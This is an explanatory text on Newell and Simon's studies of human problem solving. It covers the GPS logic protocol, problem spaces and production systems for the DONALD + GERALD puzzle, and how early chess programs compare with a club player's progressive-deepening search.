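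If so, his reasoning matched the program's up to a point, and then he did something the program could not do. When GPS got stuck, it could return to an earlier goal, but only to try something it had not yet tried. It did not review its earlier steps, identify one that later steps had shown to be wrong, and correct it. The other exceptions called for a better model of the blackboard or the rule sheet, or for a way of grouping items, but this one was evidence of a mechanism, or perhaps a set of mechanisms, that GPS lacked.

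The student's regret is also connected with how he grouped the changes. GPS had changed the two sides separately, so it had already produced the expression with only the left side changed, at goal 11. The student had asked for both changes at once and skipped that expression, so he could regret the single request and wish he had made a smaller one. A version of GPS that could change both sides together would therefore have matched his situation more closely, but it would still have needed some way to represent the thought "only the left side would have been better".

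After the correction, the student and GPS followed the same course again. The student started to apply rule 7 but stopped when he saw the "implies" he had just restored. He looked for another way to change the R, failed to find one, sighed, and said he was lost. GPS ran out of things to try at the same point. Newell and Simon interpreted the student's mild despair as the effect of several failures in a row, though nothing in the program's trace corresponds to the sigh.

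### The part of the solution outside the comparison

The trace ends in failure, but the student went on to solve the exercise. The list on the blackboard shows that he returned to rule 8, which he had rejected at the start, and used it twice. This let him keep both halves of the starting expression as separate lines, so he no longer had to choose which letter to lose.

He then took a detour. He rewrote each half with rule 6 and joined the results with rule 10, which gave him "(not-R or not-P) and (R or Q)", the expression the experimenter had written down for him as the very first step. After this he went back to the two halves and found the way out:

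1. Rule 2 turned "R implies not-P" into "P implies not-R".
2. Rule 12 joined this to "not-R implies Q", giving "P implies Q".
3. Rule 6 turned that into "not-P or Q".
4. Rule 5 turned that into "not-(P and not-Q)".
5. Rule 1 swapped the two parts to give the target.

This is close to the solution that GPS found by planning with a simplified version of the problem. Both use rule 8 twice and combine the halves with rule 12. But the student seems not to have had the whole plan before he began. Several of the expressions that the experimenter wrote on the board for him play no part in the finished proof, and neither does the detour through rule 10. If he had known that rule 12 would join the two halves, he would have had little reason to rewrite both of them with "or", because rule 12 works only on expressions with "implies".

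The student may have formed a plan partway through, after he had kept both halves and could see them on separate lines. That would still differ from GPS's planning method, which starts from a complete plan. A list of written steps cannot show whether he formed one, because it leaves out any plans he considered and dropped.

The comparison therefore covers the part of the session in which the student failed. This is a sensible place to test a theory of problem solving because people can go wrong in many ways, so a program that makes the same mistakes as a person has more in common with that person than one that only gets the same answer. But the close fit is to his first approach. His success depended on a later change of mind about rule 8, and this trace contains nothing like it. Newell and Simon warned that a program can be adjusted in many ways to fit a single short record.

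### What the later work on logic added

When Newell and Simon worked with protocols in 1961, they started with a program and looked for the student's remarks in its trace. By the time of their 1972 book, *Human Problem Solving*, they started with the person instead, a method Ohlsson (2012) describes in *The Problems with Problem Solving*.

The researcher first reads the protocol to identify the concepts the person uses and the actions the person considers. Next, the researcher turns each remark into a step from one state of the problem to another. For each kind of action, the researcher then compares all the places where the person took it to find what they have in common. If someone always turns to rule 6 when an "implies" blocks another rule, for instance, that becomes a rule of behaviour for that person. Finally, the researcher writes the rules as a program and runs it to see whether it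 solves the problem and takes the same steps as the person.

Comparing the program's steps with a student's spoken thoughts takes a good deal of judgement. Ohlsson points out that people leave out some of their steps, so the researcher has to fill them in. Two different rules may lead to the same action, and more than one rule may apply at the same moment. He also argues that the method had no systematic way to combine results from many people. A researcher could explain one student's behaviour in great detail and still have trouble saying how typical it was.

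In their summary, Simon and Newell reported that means-ends analysis was "prominent" when people proved theorems. This supports the 1961 comparison, because it means that the engineering student was not unusual in using it. They did not report what share of people's steps were of this kind. They also gave means-ends analysis a smaller place in the theory. It had been the central idea for ten years after 1957, but records from a wider range of tasks had convinced them that it was a special case of something more general.

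On this account, a person must choose at every point which of the expressions obtained so far to work from and which rule to apply to it. Any information that helps with either choice can be used. Comparing an expression with the target is one good source, but people also judge an expression or a rule by itself. The comment about complexity is a judgement of this kind about an expression. People proving theorems also frequently said that it looked as if rule 7 would apply, which is a similar judgement about a rule.

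This suggests another possible explanation of what the engineering student did. His starting expression has two halves joined by "and", with an R in each, and so does one side of rule 7. He may have chosen the rule because his expression looked like it, whereas GPS selected it because of a difference between the expression and the target. After that, the two would behave alike, since both would have to deal with the "implies" signs and then the mismatched R's. Most of the protocol would therefore fit either explanation.

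Simon and Newell also found that when earlier results remain in view, people nearly always continue from the latest one and go back only when they are in serious trouble. The student followed this pattern for much of the session, but when he said "I should have", he went back after only one difficulty, even though he could still have taken a legal step forward to the same expression.

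## Problem spaces and the DONALD + GERALD puzzle

In a logic exercise the solver can see the target and compare it with what is on the board. Many problems do not allow this. In a *cryptarithmetic* puzzle, letters stand for digits in an addition sum, and the solver has to find out which digit each letter stands for. Newell and Simon gave their subjects this one, which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had also studied in England:

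```
  DONALD
+ GERALD
--------
  ROBERT
```

Each letter stands for a different digit, and the solver starts with one hint, D = 5. The solver doesn't know the finished sum in advance, so they have no target expression to compare with the starting one. A theory of how people solve this puzzle therefore needs something broader than a list of differences.

### The puzzle and the solver's version of it

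Simon and Newell distinguished the *task environment*, which is the problem as an all-knowing observer would describe it, from the *problem space*, which is the way a particular person represents the problem in order to work on it. The problem space consists of the states the person can reach and the operators that lead from one state to another.

The task environment of this puzzle includes the ten letters, the rules of addition and everything that follows from them, such as the fact that E must be 9, whether or not anyone notices it. The problem space contains only what the solver can think of, so two people can have the same task environment but different problem spaces. One may see the puzzle as choosing a digit for every letter and checking the sum. Another may also think about carries and about odd and even numbers, and can then work out parts of the answer without guessing.

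Each state in a problem space is a *state of knowledge*, meaning what the solver knows about the problem at a given moment and can recall in a fraction of a second. After adding the right-hand column, a solver knows that D is 5, T is 0 and there is a 1 to carry. A state can also include incomplete facts, such as "R is odd".

The theory uses *productions* to describe how a person chooses the next step. A production is a rule with a condition, which tests the current state of knowledge, and an action, which applies one or more operators. A *production system* is an ordered list of productions. The program carries out the first production whose condition holds, which usually changes the state of knowledge, and then goes through the list again. Psychologists later built much broader models of the mind as production systems.

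### Working out the sum

With D fixed, nine letters and nine digits remain. The first letter can have any of nine digits and the next any of eight, which makes 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 possible assignments. Simon and Newell estimated that someone who tried five a minute would need a month to solve the puzzle. Trying them all would take about fifty days without a break, but on average the right one would turn up halfway through. Many people, however, solve it in ten minutes or less.

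They can do this because the columns share letters, so a fact about one column helps with others. With a good combination lock, a wrong combination gives no clue to the right one. A useful heuristic for the puzzle is to work on the most constrained column first. A solver who knows two of the digits in a column can find the third by arithmetic. The solver then fills in that digit wherever its letter appears and looks for the column that is now most constrained.

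Here is one way through the puzzle, with the columns numbered from right to left.

1. **T = 0.** Column 1 is D + D = T. Since 5 + 5 = 10, T is 0 and there is a 1 to carry.
2. **E = 9.** Column 5 is O + E = O. Adding E and any carry leaves the O unchanged, so together they must make 0 or 10. E can't be 0, because T is. It must be 9, with a 1 carried into the column and another carried out.
3. **R = 7.** Column 2 is L + L = R, plus the 1 carried from column 1. Twice any number is even, so R is odd. Column 6 is 5 + G = R, plus a carry, so R is greater than 5. That leaves 7 or 9, and E has taken the 9.
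4. **A = 4.** Column 3 is A + A = E. Since 9 is odd, there must be a 1 carried in from column 2. Twice A is then 8 or 18, and A can't be 9.
5. **L = 8.** Column 2 must produce a 7 and carry 1, so L + L + 1 = 17.
6. **G = 1.** Column 6 is now 5 + G + 1 = 7.
7. **N = 6, B = 3 and O = 2.** These letters share the digits 2, 3 and 6. Column 4 is N + 7 = B, with a 1 to carry, so N must be 3 more than B. That makes N 6 and B 3, and leaves 2 for O.

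The sum is 526,485 + 197,485 = 723,970.

Simon and Newell pointed out that the first six letters need no trial and error. Even someone who guessed the last three would have only six arrangements to try. They reported that people who solve the puzzle work out the letters in roughly this order: T, then E and R, then A and L, then G, then N and B, then O.

But the heuristic depends on the problem space. Only T and G come from simply adding or subtracting known digits. The other steps use facts about carries, odd numbers or which of two numbers is greater. Someone whose problem space contains only complete guesses cannot take step 3, because that space has no state in which R is known to be odd but its value is still unknown.

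The size of a problem space has little to do with how hard the problem is, provided that the solver can ignore most of the space. Simon and Newell estimated from thinking-aloud records that a person visits about ten states of knowledge a minute. At that rate, even a few thousand states are effectively infinite. People also have trouble with much smaller spaces. The Tower of Hanoi with four discs has only 81 possible arrangements, which a person could visit in about eight minutes, but adults still have to think about it. With five discs there are 243 arrangements, and most people find the puzzle very difficult, so they evidently can't or won't do much trial and error.

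### Subject 3

Newell analysed one person's attempt at DONALD + GERALD in great detail in a 1967 report, and he and Simon returned to it in chapter 6 of their 1972 book. They called this person Subject 3. Waterman and Newell's *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence* (1971) includes the opening of Subject 3's protocol and a simplified version of the analysis.

In their instructions, the researchers explained the puzzle and asked the subject to talk all the time, saying whatever was on his mind, "however fragmentary, trivial, apparently irrelevant, impolitic, or indiscreet". If he fell silent for more than a moment, the experimenter would ask him to talk. The researchers taped the whole session and noted what he wrote and when. They then divided the transcript into at least 286 numbered phrases, each about a single topic.

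The simplest phrases are the most useful for working out his problem space, because they leave little doubt about what he means. "Each D is 5" shows that he can think of a letter as having a value. Other phrases show him thinking that R is odd, that R is greater than 5, that N is less than 3, or that R "could be 9 also".

Waterman and Newell's simplified version of his problem space allows seven kinds of knowledge about the puzzle:

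- a letter has a certain value, because he has worked it out
- a letter has a certain value, because he is assuming it
- a letter or carry is greater than a certain digit
- it is smaller than a certain digit
- it is odd
- it is even
- it could have a certain value

The solver has four operators for getting new knowledge. He can work through a column, assign a value to a letter or carry, list its possible values, or test whether a letter can be a certain digit. He assigned a value when he said "Suppose O were 1," and he tested a digit when he remarked that E could not be 9 because he had used the 9 for R.

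Waterman and Newell called this the *augmented* problem space and wrote that most adults with a Western, moderately technical education use it. Subject 3 had a suitable problem space but did not go straight to the answer. Early on, he concluded that G must be even. Since D is 5 and R is odd, this would be right if there were no carry into column 6, but there is one, and G is 1. Three phrases later, he was considering a carry from E + O.

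By phrase 69 the subject thought L had to be 3. This gives R = 7, as L = 8 does, since 3 + 3 + 1 = 7, but it doesn't produce the carry that column 3 needs. Around phrase 200 he was trying 9 for R. At phrase 286 he asked whether he was "only two numbers short". A person can therefore have all the ideas needed for the short solution and still spend a long time on other routes.

### How to read a problem behaviour graph

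A *problem behaviour graph* shows a person's route through a problem space. Each box is a state of knowledge, and each line between boxes is an operator. Time runs from left to right along a row and then down to the next row. If the solver goes back to an earlier state, the researcher draws a new box for it below the old one and continues from there.

The opening of Subject 3's graph looks like this in simplified form:

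```
[D = 5] --column 1--> [T = 0, carry 1] --column 2--> [R is odd]
                              |
                      [T = 0, carry 1] --column 2--> [R is odd]
```

The subject worked through column 1 and found that T was 0, then worked through column 2 and concluded that R was odd. The second row of the graph shows him going through column 2 again, in phrases 23 to 25, and reaching the same conclusion. The graph leaves out what he wrote down and how he chose to work on R.

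Even this short piece of the graph involves some interpretation. In the three phrases behind the second row, Subject 3 explained that any two numbers added together make an even number, and that the 1 makes it odd. This is false as stated, since 2 + 3 is odd, but he presumably meant any number added to itself. The graph shows him working through the column a second time, but he began with "because", so he may only have been giving his reason for what he had just said.

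The graph becomes more useful when a solver meets a contradiction. In an example invented by Waterman and Newell, the solver assumes that L = 3, so column 2 gives R = 7. But the solver also has G = 4 with no carry into column 6, so that column gives R = 9. The solver drops the assumption about L and everything that followed from it, and later tries L = 2. The abandoned boxes stay in the graph and the new attempt branches off below them, so the graph preserves mistakes that would not appear in a finished solution.

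Drawing a graph by hand is slow, so Waterman and Newell wrote a program, PAS-I, to do it from the numbered phrases. They gave it the problem space and a set of rules for interpreting the subject's language. The program filled in unspoken steps by treating every piece of knowledge as the result of an earlier operator and searching for one that could have produced it.

A subject who knows that R is 7, for example, might have worked it out from column 6, with G = 2 and no carry, or from column 2, by assuming that L was 3. PAS-I compares such possibilities with what the subject already seems to know and selects the one that fits best. This makes the researcher's assumptions explicit, which is an advantage over informal judgement. But Waterman and Newell had not yet examined whether other graphs might fit the same words equally well. The program also couldn't interpret some phrases, including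 one about making "the O = the O" in column 5.

### Rules for choosing the next step

The graph records what Subject 3 did, and the production system is meant to explain why he did it. Waterman and Newell printed these four rules from the larger set, in simplified form.

| Rule | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | a letter or carry has a value | find a column that contains it and work through the column |
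| P2 | the goal is to find the value of a letter or carry | find a column that contains it and work through the column for that value |
| P9 | the goal is to find the values of a set of letters | pick one of the letters and make its value the goal |
| P11 | the solver has worked out a letter's value | test whether the letter is allowed to have it |

The state of knowledge starts with D = 5 and the goal of finding the value of every letter. The rules then reproduce the opening of the session as follows.

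| Phrases | What Subject 3 said | Rules | What the program did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–7 | Looked at the two D's, each of them 5, and concluded that T was zero | P1, then P11 | Found column 1, worked out that T = 0 with 1 to carry, and tested whether T could be 0 |
| 10–11 | Asked whether he had any other T's, and answered no | P1 | Looked for another column with a T and found none |
| 14–18 | Mentioned two A's and two L's, then came to R | P9 | Picked R and made its value the goal |
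| 20–22 | Said that two L's made an R, that he was carrying 1, and that R had to be odd | P2 | Found column 2, worked through it for R, and concluded that R is odd |

P1 accounts rather well for the question about other T's. Subject 3 had just found the value of T, and a person with this rule would look for somewhere to use that value. The same rule had led him to column 1 at the beginning. Waterman and Newell reported that almost every subject had a rule of this kind for using new information. All the subjects also had a rule for tracing a contradiction back to the fact or assumption behind it.

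The fit is looser in other places. Subject 3 said nothing that clearly corresponds to the test of whether T could be 0. P9 does not explain why he mentioned the A's and L's but settled on R. Between the questions about T and his remark about the A's, he noticed another D on the left and said that this gave him a 5 there. P1 seems to require working through that column too, but he moved on. Waterman and Newell treated the remark about the D as part of writing down a result and left it out of the graph.

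The four rules also don't determine the order of events. As soon as T has a value, the conditions of both P1 and P11 hold, and the choice between them depends on the rest of the production system. The printed rules don't reproduce the second visit to column 2 either, which requires further rules for recognising the need to repeat a step.

A production system could fit a protocol perfectly if it had a separate rule for every state, with the subject's next step as the action. Waterman and Newell called this a trivial solution. The useful task is to replace those rules with a much smaller set that applies to different letters and columns. Ohlsson notes that researchers therefore judge a model partly by the number of rules relative to the number of states, as well as by the share of the subject's steps that the rules cover.

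A further difficulty was that a single operator in the problem space, "work through a column", produced different kinds of knowledge at different times. Newell's table of how Subject 3 used it has 70 entries. With D = 5, he worked out a digit for T from column 1. He once learned only that R was odd from column 2, but when he supposed that L was 1, he got R = 3. He learned from column 6 that R was greater than 5, and from column 5 that E might be 9.

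By 1971 the researchers had written two programs for this operator, and neither fully fitted the data. In Waterman and Newell's planned comparison, a rule that led to column 2 would count as consistent with "R is odd" even if the program could not reach that conclusion itself. Such a match would be stronger evidence of what Subject 3 chose to work on than of how he reasoned about it.

The operator for listing a letter's possible values was much easier to describe, because two facts nearly define it. The values Subject 3 listed always agreed with what he knew, and he almost always went from low to high.

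### People who saw the puzzle differently

Other subjects had trouble before they reached these details. In the 1972 book, Simon and Newell linked the differences to how much people already knew about adding long numbers. Those who knew a lot could think in terms of letter values, carries and odd and even numbers, as Subject 3 did. Some of those who knew less worked in a more basic space, trying random combinations until they gave up. Others tried dozens of problem spaces, none well suited to the puzzle.

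This limits what one can conclude from the usual order of the letters, which describes only people who solved the puzzle and leaves out those who guessed at random and gave up. It also means that a single program cannot represent everyone. A rule about odd numbers may explain Subject 3's next step, but it would not help predict what someone who never thinks about odd numbers will do. The study of Subject 3 takes his problem space as given and does not explain how people arrive at one.

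### The four propositions of 1970

Simon and Newell did think that some things were the same for everyone. They summed up their theory in four propositions:

1. A few broad characteristics of the human thinker, and only a few, stay the same across tasks and people.
2. These characteristics are enough to ensure that a person represents a task environment as a problem space and solves the problem within it.
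3. The structure of the task environment determines which structures the problem space can have.
4. The structure of the problem space determines which programs the person can use to solve the problem.

The last two propositions set limits but leave room for choice. Because the puzzle is an addition sum, a person can think in terms of carries but doesn't have to. Someone who does can work on the most constrained column first, but can also guess. The propositions therefore allow for differences between subjects, but they don't predict which problem space a given person will use.

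The few constant characteristics describe a thinker who does one thing at a time and can keep only a little in mind. Simon and Newell identified them partly from problem solving and partly from simpler laboratory tasks.

| Characteristic | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Thinking is serial, with one process at a time | In laboratory problem solving, people always seem to search in sequence, adding a little knowledge at each step |
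| Each elementary process takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds | Experiments with searching lists and simple arithmetic suggest about 200 milliseconds to move symbols into or out of short-term memory |
| Short-term memory holds only a few symbols | Experiments in which people recall items immediately suggest about seven |
| Long-term memory has practically unlimited room but is slow to store new things | Rote-learning experiments suggest 5 to 10 seconds for each symbol |

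Simon and Newell accepted that the early stages of seeing and hearing involve parallel processing. Their claim that processing is serial was about what comes afterwards. Some critics had argued that people must process many things in parallel, because they are easily distracted and good at recognising what they perceive. Simon and Newell replied that a serial system could have these traits too. This answers the claim that only a parallel system could have them, but it does not show that people process things serially.

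Slow storage strongly affects how people search. At ten states of knowledge a minute, a solver spends about six seconds on each. If storing a single symbol takes 5 to 10 seconds, a solver who tried to memorise every state would have little time for anything else.

Taking the most constrained column first suits a solver with limited memory. Solvers can write each digit in place of its letter as soon as it is certain, so the page holds much of what they would otherwise have to remember. If they never need to guess, they also have no failed guesses to keep track of. They still have to remember partial findings such as "R is odd", which can't be written into the sum as a digit, and they sometimes make mistakes and have to go back.

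Simon and Newell took the order in which people usually work out the letters as important evidence that people think serially and have small short-term memories. An error-free serial solver using this heuristic would have to follow that order, and people roughly do. The order is good evidence that people don't try complete assignments blindly, but it is weaker evidence about memory. Much of the order comes from the puzzle itself, since a solver using this heuristic can't work out A before knowing E, even with a huge memory.

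Simon and Newell recognised that people adapt to the task, so much of what they do reflects the task and reveals little about the system that does the thinking. The system's limits become visible only when a task pushes it hard enough, so the figures for the size and speed of memory come from experiments on recall, rote learning and simple mental operations rather than from DONALD + GERALD.

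## Chess programs and one player's choice of a move

A person solving DONALD + GERALD can write down each digit once it is certain. A chess player can be certain of less, because an opponent answers every move and will choose the most harmful reply. The rules also forbid trying a move on the board and taking it back, so the player has to explore moves mentally. Newell, Shaw and Simon had set chess aside for logic but soon returned to it, first with a program that chose moves and later with a close study of one person choosing one move.

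### Searching everything and searching a little

The mathematician Norbert Wiener outlined the basic scheme for computer chess, now called *minimax*, in 1948, before the programs were written. The computer plays out possible moves and replies, scores the positions they lead to, and works backward, assuming each side will make its best move.

Suppose White has two possible moves. After the first, Black can reach a position that scores +3 for White or one that scores −1. After the second, Black's replies score +1 and 0. Black will pick the lower score each time, so the first move is worth −1 and the second is worth 0. White should play the second, even though only the first could lead to +3.

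Chess is difficult to search because there are so many positions. In *An Example of Human Chess Play*, Newell and Simon (1964) estimated about 30 possible moves at each turn and about 80 turns in a game, counting both sides, which makes roughly 10^120 possible games. Wiener proposed stopping the search after a few turns and scoring the positions reached. One of the first chess programs, from 1957, did essentially this. It looked four turns ahead and examined about a million positions for each move.

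Newell, Shaw and Simon's 1958 program, NSS, was much more selective. They built it around separate goals, such as keeping the balance of material and controlling the centre of the board. Each goal had its own *move generator*, a routine that proposed only moves likely to serve that goal, and its own way of evaluating a position. The generator for material, for example, might list only the moves that add a defender to an attacked piece. The Computer History Museum's *The Minimax Algorithm and Alpha-Beta Pruning* describes such rules of thumb as well-known chess strategies used to reduce the search.

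In outline, a program of this kind chooses a move in four steps:

1. The generators propose a few plausible moves.
2. For each one, the program follows plausible replies and continuations until it reaches a quiet position, for example one in which neither side can capture anything.
3. It scores the quiet positions and works back by minimax to a value for the original move.
4. It plays the first move whose value reaches a preset level.

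Because of the fourth step, the program only has to find an acceptable move, not the best one. The order in which the generators produce moves therefore affects which move it plays and how long it takes to choose.

Newell and Simon printed the complete search tree of one of their programs choosing a move for Black. The program considered five possibilities for its first turn: three queen moves, a knight move, and a "no-move", in which it skipped its turn to see what White could do. The tree can be read on a page or two. Most other programs of the time produced trees too large for a person to inspect, and the largest searches ran to about 800,000 positions.

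Newell and Simon wrote that the programs as a group played "chess of modest caliber", and they thought an ordinary member of a college chess club was much better than any of them. They considered the strongest to be a 1962 program by Alan Kotok and other students at MIT, which sometimes did well against quite good players who gave it a large advantage, such as playing without their queen. None of the programs was close to being the computer champion that Simon and Newell had publicly predicted.

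For a chess program meant to simulate human thinking, the size of the search matters more than playing strength. A weak program that examines a few dozen positions might work as a person does, but one that examines tens of thousands almost certainly does not, however well it plays.

### A checkmate in 52 branches

The same selective approach did much better on the narrower task of finding checkmates. In 1962, Simon and Simon proposed a theory that expert players use selective search to discover checkmates many moves ahead, a feat that makes great players look like prodigies of memory. According to *Skill in Chess* (Simon and Chase, 1988), further work turned this theory into a running computer program, MATER.

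Baylor and Simon described MATER in 1966 and called it a chess analyst because it does not play games. Given a position, it looks only for a checkmating combination, which is a series of forcing moves that includes a sacrifice and ends in checkmate. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the first version considered only checks for the attacking side, and the second considered moves that threaten mate on the next turn. Both versions first tried the moves that left the defender the fewest replies.

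This rule follows from the definition of checkmate, in which the king is under attack and the defender has no legal reply. The number of replies is therefore a rough measure of how close the attacker is to mate. The rule also keeps the search tree narrow, because looking several moves further ahead adds few branches if each attacking move leaves only one or two replies.

In a position from a game between Edward Lasker and Thomas, the mating program found a checkmate eight moves deep after examining only 52 branches. With 30 choices per turn, an exhaustive search to the same depth would have to follow more than 10^22 lines. The result shows that someone who can examine only a few dozen possibilities could still find a very deep mate. This result does not extend to quieter positions, where the best move may leave the opponent free to do almost anything and counting replies gives little guidance.

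### What de Groot had found about players

The comparison with people relied on work that Adriaan de Groot had begun before there were any chess programs. He collected thinking-aloud protocols between 1938 and 1943, as he explains in *Thought and choice in chess* (de Groot, 1978). He showed each player an unfamiliar position from a real game and asked for a move. His subjects ranged from good club players to grandmasters. He had no tape recorder, so he wrote down what they said.

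De Groot's players spent much of their time searching, but they covered very little of the tree. Newell and Simon saw no evidence that any player considered more than a hundred positions in an analysis lasting up to about fifteen minutes. The protocols probably undercount the positions, since players may consider some without mentioning them, but Newell and Simon thought the true number could not be more than twice as high.

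Strong players did not search noticeably more than weaker ones. De Groot could not separate the two groups by statistics such as the number of positions examined. He succeeded only with a test of memory for positions the players had seen for a few seconds.

According to de Groot, a player first takes in the position, then explores some possibilities, examines one or two more fully, and tries to prove that the favourite is the right move. The player often returns to the same move several times, examining earlier lines more carefully, trying new side branches, or looking further ahead. De Groot called this *progressive deepening*.

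### Seventeen minutes with Position A

For their 1964 study, Newell and Simon used a protocol that Harvey Wagner had obtained from a member of a college chess club. The player had to choose White's next move in Position A from de Groot's book. He could take as long as a normal game would allow. He talked for almost 17 minutes, at about 115 words a minute, while a tape recorder ran.

Position A comes from a game de Groot played in 1936. The two sides have equal material. White can use a bishop to capture a black knight in the centre, and Black can recapture in several ways. De Groot's analysis showed that White's capture wins by force, and four of the five grandmasters who studied the position for him chose it.

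The club player chose it too. Newell and Simon divided his analysis into 25 episodes, which they grouped into seven scenes.

| Start (min:sec) | Episodes | What he did | What he concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 1 | Counted the pieces and listed the threats | Black's queen could take a pawn |
| 1:20 | 2–5 | Followed the bishop's capture of the knight | It won a pawn, or perhaps a piece for a pawn |
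| 5:00 | 6–10 | Looked quickly at other ideas | None of them was any good |
| 6:25 | 11–14 | Went back over the capture | Black had a recapture he had overlooked, and the exchange won nothing |
| 9:00 | 15–18 | Looked for a way to checkmate on the king's side | A black bishop was in the way, and his own bishop would have to move anyway |
| 12:15 | 19–24 | Checked Black's ways of recapturing | White did well against each of them |
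| 16:20 | 25 | Decided | Bishop takes knight |

The player chose the same move as the grandmasters without seeing why it wins. He never recognized that one of Black's bishops was poorly defended and could be attacked. He also missed the correct reply to one of Black's recaptures, a knight move that attacks Black's queen and a rook at the same time. Judged only by his final move, he would have looked equal to the grandmasters.

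To find out which moves the player had considered, Newell and Simon had to decide when he was imagining a move and when he was only describing the board. His remark that the black queen was threatening a pawn does not mean that he thought through the capture. When he said that a bishop could take a knight and went on to Black's reply, he was clearly considering a move. They found this distinction easy to make in most of the protocol.

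Other remarks were harder to interpret. In one passage the player named several captures in quick succession, and it is hard to tell which were new moves and which were corrections of what he had just said. He also said that Black's king side was "in sad shape", which was untrue by most reasonable definitions. Newell and Simon could not tell whether he had a general idea in mind or was leading up to his next remark, about a possible checkmate.

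By Newell and Simon's count, the player considered 64 positions, including the one on the board, and explicitly mentioned all but four of them. This total is within de Groot's limit of a hundred and close to the number in the programs' selective searches. The player considered about four new positions a minute. Simon and Newell's later estimate of ten states of knowledge a minute is higher, but the chess figure doesn't include positions he returned to.

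### The order in which he searched

Two programs can examine the same positions in different orders, and the order determines how much each must store. In a tiny tree, for example, White can play A or B. Black can answer A with A1 or A2, and B with B1 or B2.

| Strategy | Order of search | What the searcher must remember |
|---|---|---|
| Depth-first | A, A1, back to A, A2, then B, B1, back to B, B2 | The line leading to the current position |
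| Breadth-first | A, B, then A1, A2, B1, B2 | Every position still waiting for a closer look |
| Progressive deepening | A, A1, back to the board; A, A2, back to the board; B, B1, and so on | The current position and a summary of how each first move is doing |

Most chess programs searched depth-first, finishing everything below one move before going on to the next. This suits minimax, because the values a program needs to compare become available together. Some theorem-proving programs had used breadth-first search, which avoids going very deep in one place before finding something obvious in another, but no game-playing program had.

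The club player instead followed one line with little or no branching until he could judge the result, then went back to the position on the board and began again. Newell and Simon counted 23 such starts. They began with only eight different moves, because he kept returning to the same few ideas, above all capturing the knight. Late in the session, he sometimes restarted from the position just after the capture, which he knew thoroughly by then.

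When the player had finished with one reply, he went back to the position on the board and repeated the moves in between before trying another, whereas a depth-first searcher would have stepped back only one turn. Though seemingly wasteful, this method required little memory, because he had to keep in mind only one imagined position, which he could think of as a few changes to the board in front of him. If he lost track of the pieces, he could drop the line and start again from the board.

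Simple progressive deepening would produce only single lines of moves, but the player's search had some side branches, so Newell and Simon proposed a modified version. At each imagined position, the player may glance at several moves but follows only one of them further. A drawing of one such exploration resembles "a skinny Christmas tree", with a trunk and a tuft of short branches at each level.

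The player's search branched in 15 places, and 11 of them had exactly this form. In one of the other four, it was unclear whether he had thought of an exchange of rooks as two moves or one. Another came in his final summary, when he went through his answers to Black's possible replies. In the remaining two, he dropped back to a familiar position instead of to the board.

Newell and Simon designed the modified strategy after seeing this protocol, so the result of 11 out of 15 shows how well it describes this session, not how well it would predict another. Their case against the depth-first and breadth-first strategies is stronger, because neither would produce the repeated returns to the board that the player explicitly described.

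### Why people do not search as MATER does

MATER searched in yet another order, which Simon and Newell called *scan-and-search*. The program keeps a list of positions it has reached anywhere in the tree and picks the most promising one. It explores a few moves ahead, evaluates the new positions, and adds them to the list. Then it picks again from the whole list. If a line starts well but becomes less attractive, the program can switch at once to a better position elsewhere.

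Simon and Newell judged scan-and-search much more efficient than progressive deepening, yet people did not use it in chess or in any other task the two had studied. They attributed this to the limits of human memory. A player using scan-and-search would need to keep many positions ready for comparison, but short-term memory is too small to hold them and long-term memory is too slow to store them.

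Chess players' habit of going back to the board after every line of moves is better evidence about memory than the order in which people solve DONALD + GERALD. The rules of chess don't require the habit, and de Groot found it in all his players even though a more efficient method exists, so the explanation probably lies in the players.

In the logic exercises, where earlier results stayed in view, people usually continued from the latest one. In chess, players constantly return to the position on the board, the only one in view. In both cases, people seem to organize their search around what they can see and so don't have to remember. If so, players who could set out several imagined positions on spare boards should need to return to the original one less often.

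### Six rules for changing course

The modified strategy describes how the player moved through a line, but not why he took up one first move and dropped another. Newell and Simon suggested six rules to explain these choices and checked each against the episodes.

| Rule | Hits and misses |
|---|---|
| 1. Analyse each first move separately, using only what earlier episodes about that move have shown | No clear misses |
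| 2. Begin with normal moves and go on to more unusual ones | Fits the episodes very consistently |
| 3. Stay with a first move while the results are good, and switch after a bad one | 16 hits and 2 misses in 21 cases; another rule took priority in the other 3 |
| 4. Sometimes let the opponent play moves that help you, to see whether an idea could work at all | A few hits; misses are impossible |
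| 5. Break off to examine a promising move discovered along the way | 4 hits, no misses |
| 6. Before settling on a move, check for alternatives | 1 hit, 1 miss |

Newell and Simon thought there was substantial evidence for the first three rules and less for the others. The table gives some reason to be more cautious. They had trouble imagining what a violation of rule 1 would look like, so the lack of violations is weak evidence for it. Rule 4 does not specify when a player should apply it, so no episode could count against it.

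Rule 2 depends on what "normal" means. When a piece was under attack, this player's normal response was to defend it. If he went over the line again, he might consider a counterattack on something equally valuable, then a counterattack that lost material, and finally ignoring the attack. In later episodes he did move along such a scale. But Newell and Simon acknowledged that many good players would regard a counterattack as normal in many positions, so nobody can use the rule to predict another player's choices without first working out that player's scale.

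The third rule is the easiest to test, because the player usually said whether a line had turned out well. It missed twice. The first miss came when he continued with an idea after an unfavourable result. The second came in episode 20, when he reviewed Black's replies to the capture, found that they all led to complications, and continued with the capture anyway. The second counts as a miss only if the review was an exploration rather than a summary.

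The hit for rule 6 came at about five minutes. The player had just concluded that the capture would win a piece for a pawn, but he said, "Let's see if there's anything else here," and tried five other ideas. A program that accepted the first good-enough move could have stopped there. By continuing, he discovered in later episodes that he had overlooked a recapture, and for several minutes he thought the move was worth nothing. He then found new reasons for playing it. The miss came at the end, when he made no last survey of alternatives.

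In episodes 15 to 18, the player worked backward from a goal. He noticed that a bishop and queen on two particular squares would give checkmate, looked for a way to get them there, and saw that a black bishop prevented it. He then made getting rid of that bishop his next goal. This is means-ends analysis, and it became possible only when he had a definite arrangement of pieces in mind, because the wish for checkmate alone would not have suggested any move. In pursuing this plan, he also allowed Black some convenient replies, as rule 4 permits.

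### How he thought of moves and judged them

Newell and Simon next asked where the individual moves came from. They found 74 positions at which the player had to come up with a move, leaving out the board position, the ends of lines and his two summaries. At 21 of these positions, he repeated a move he had considered before. At the other 53, he named one new move 43 times, two moves nine times, and three moves once.

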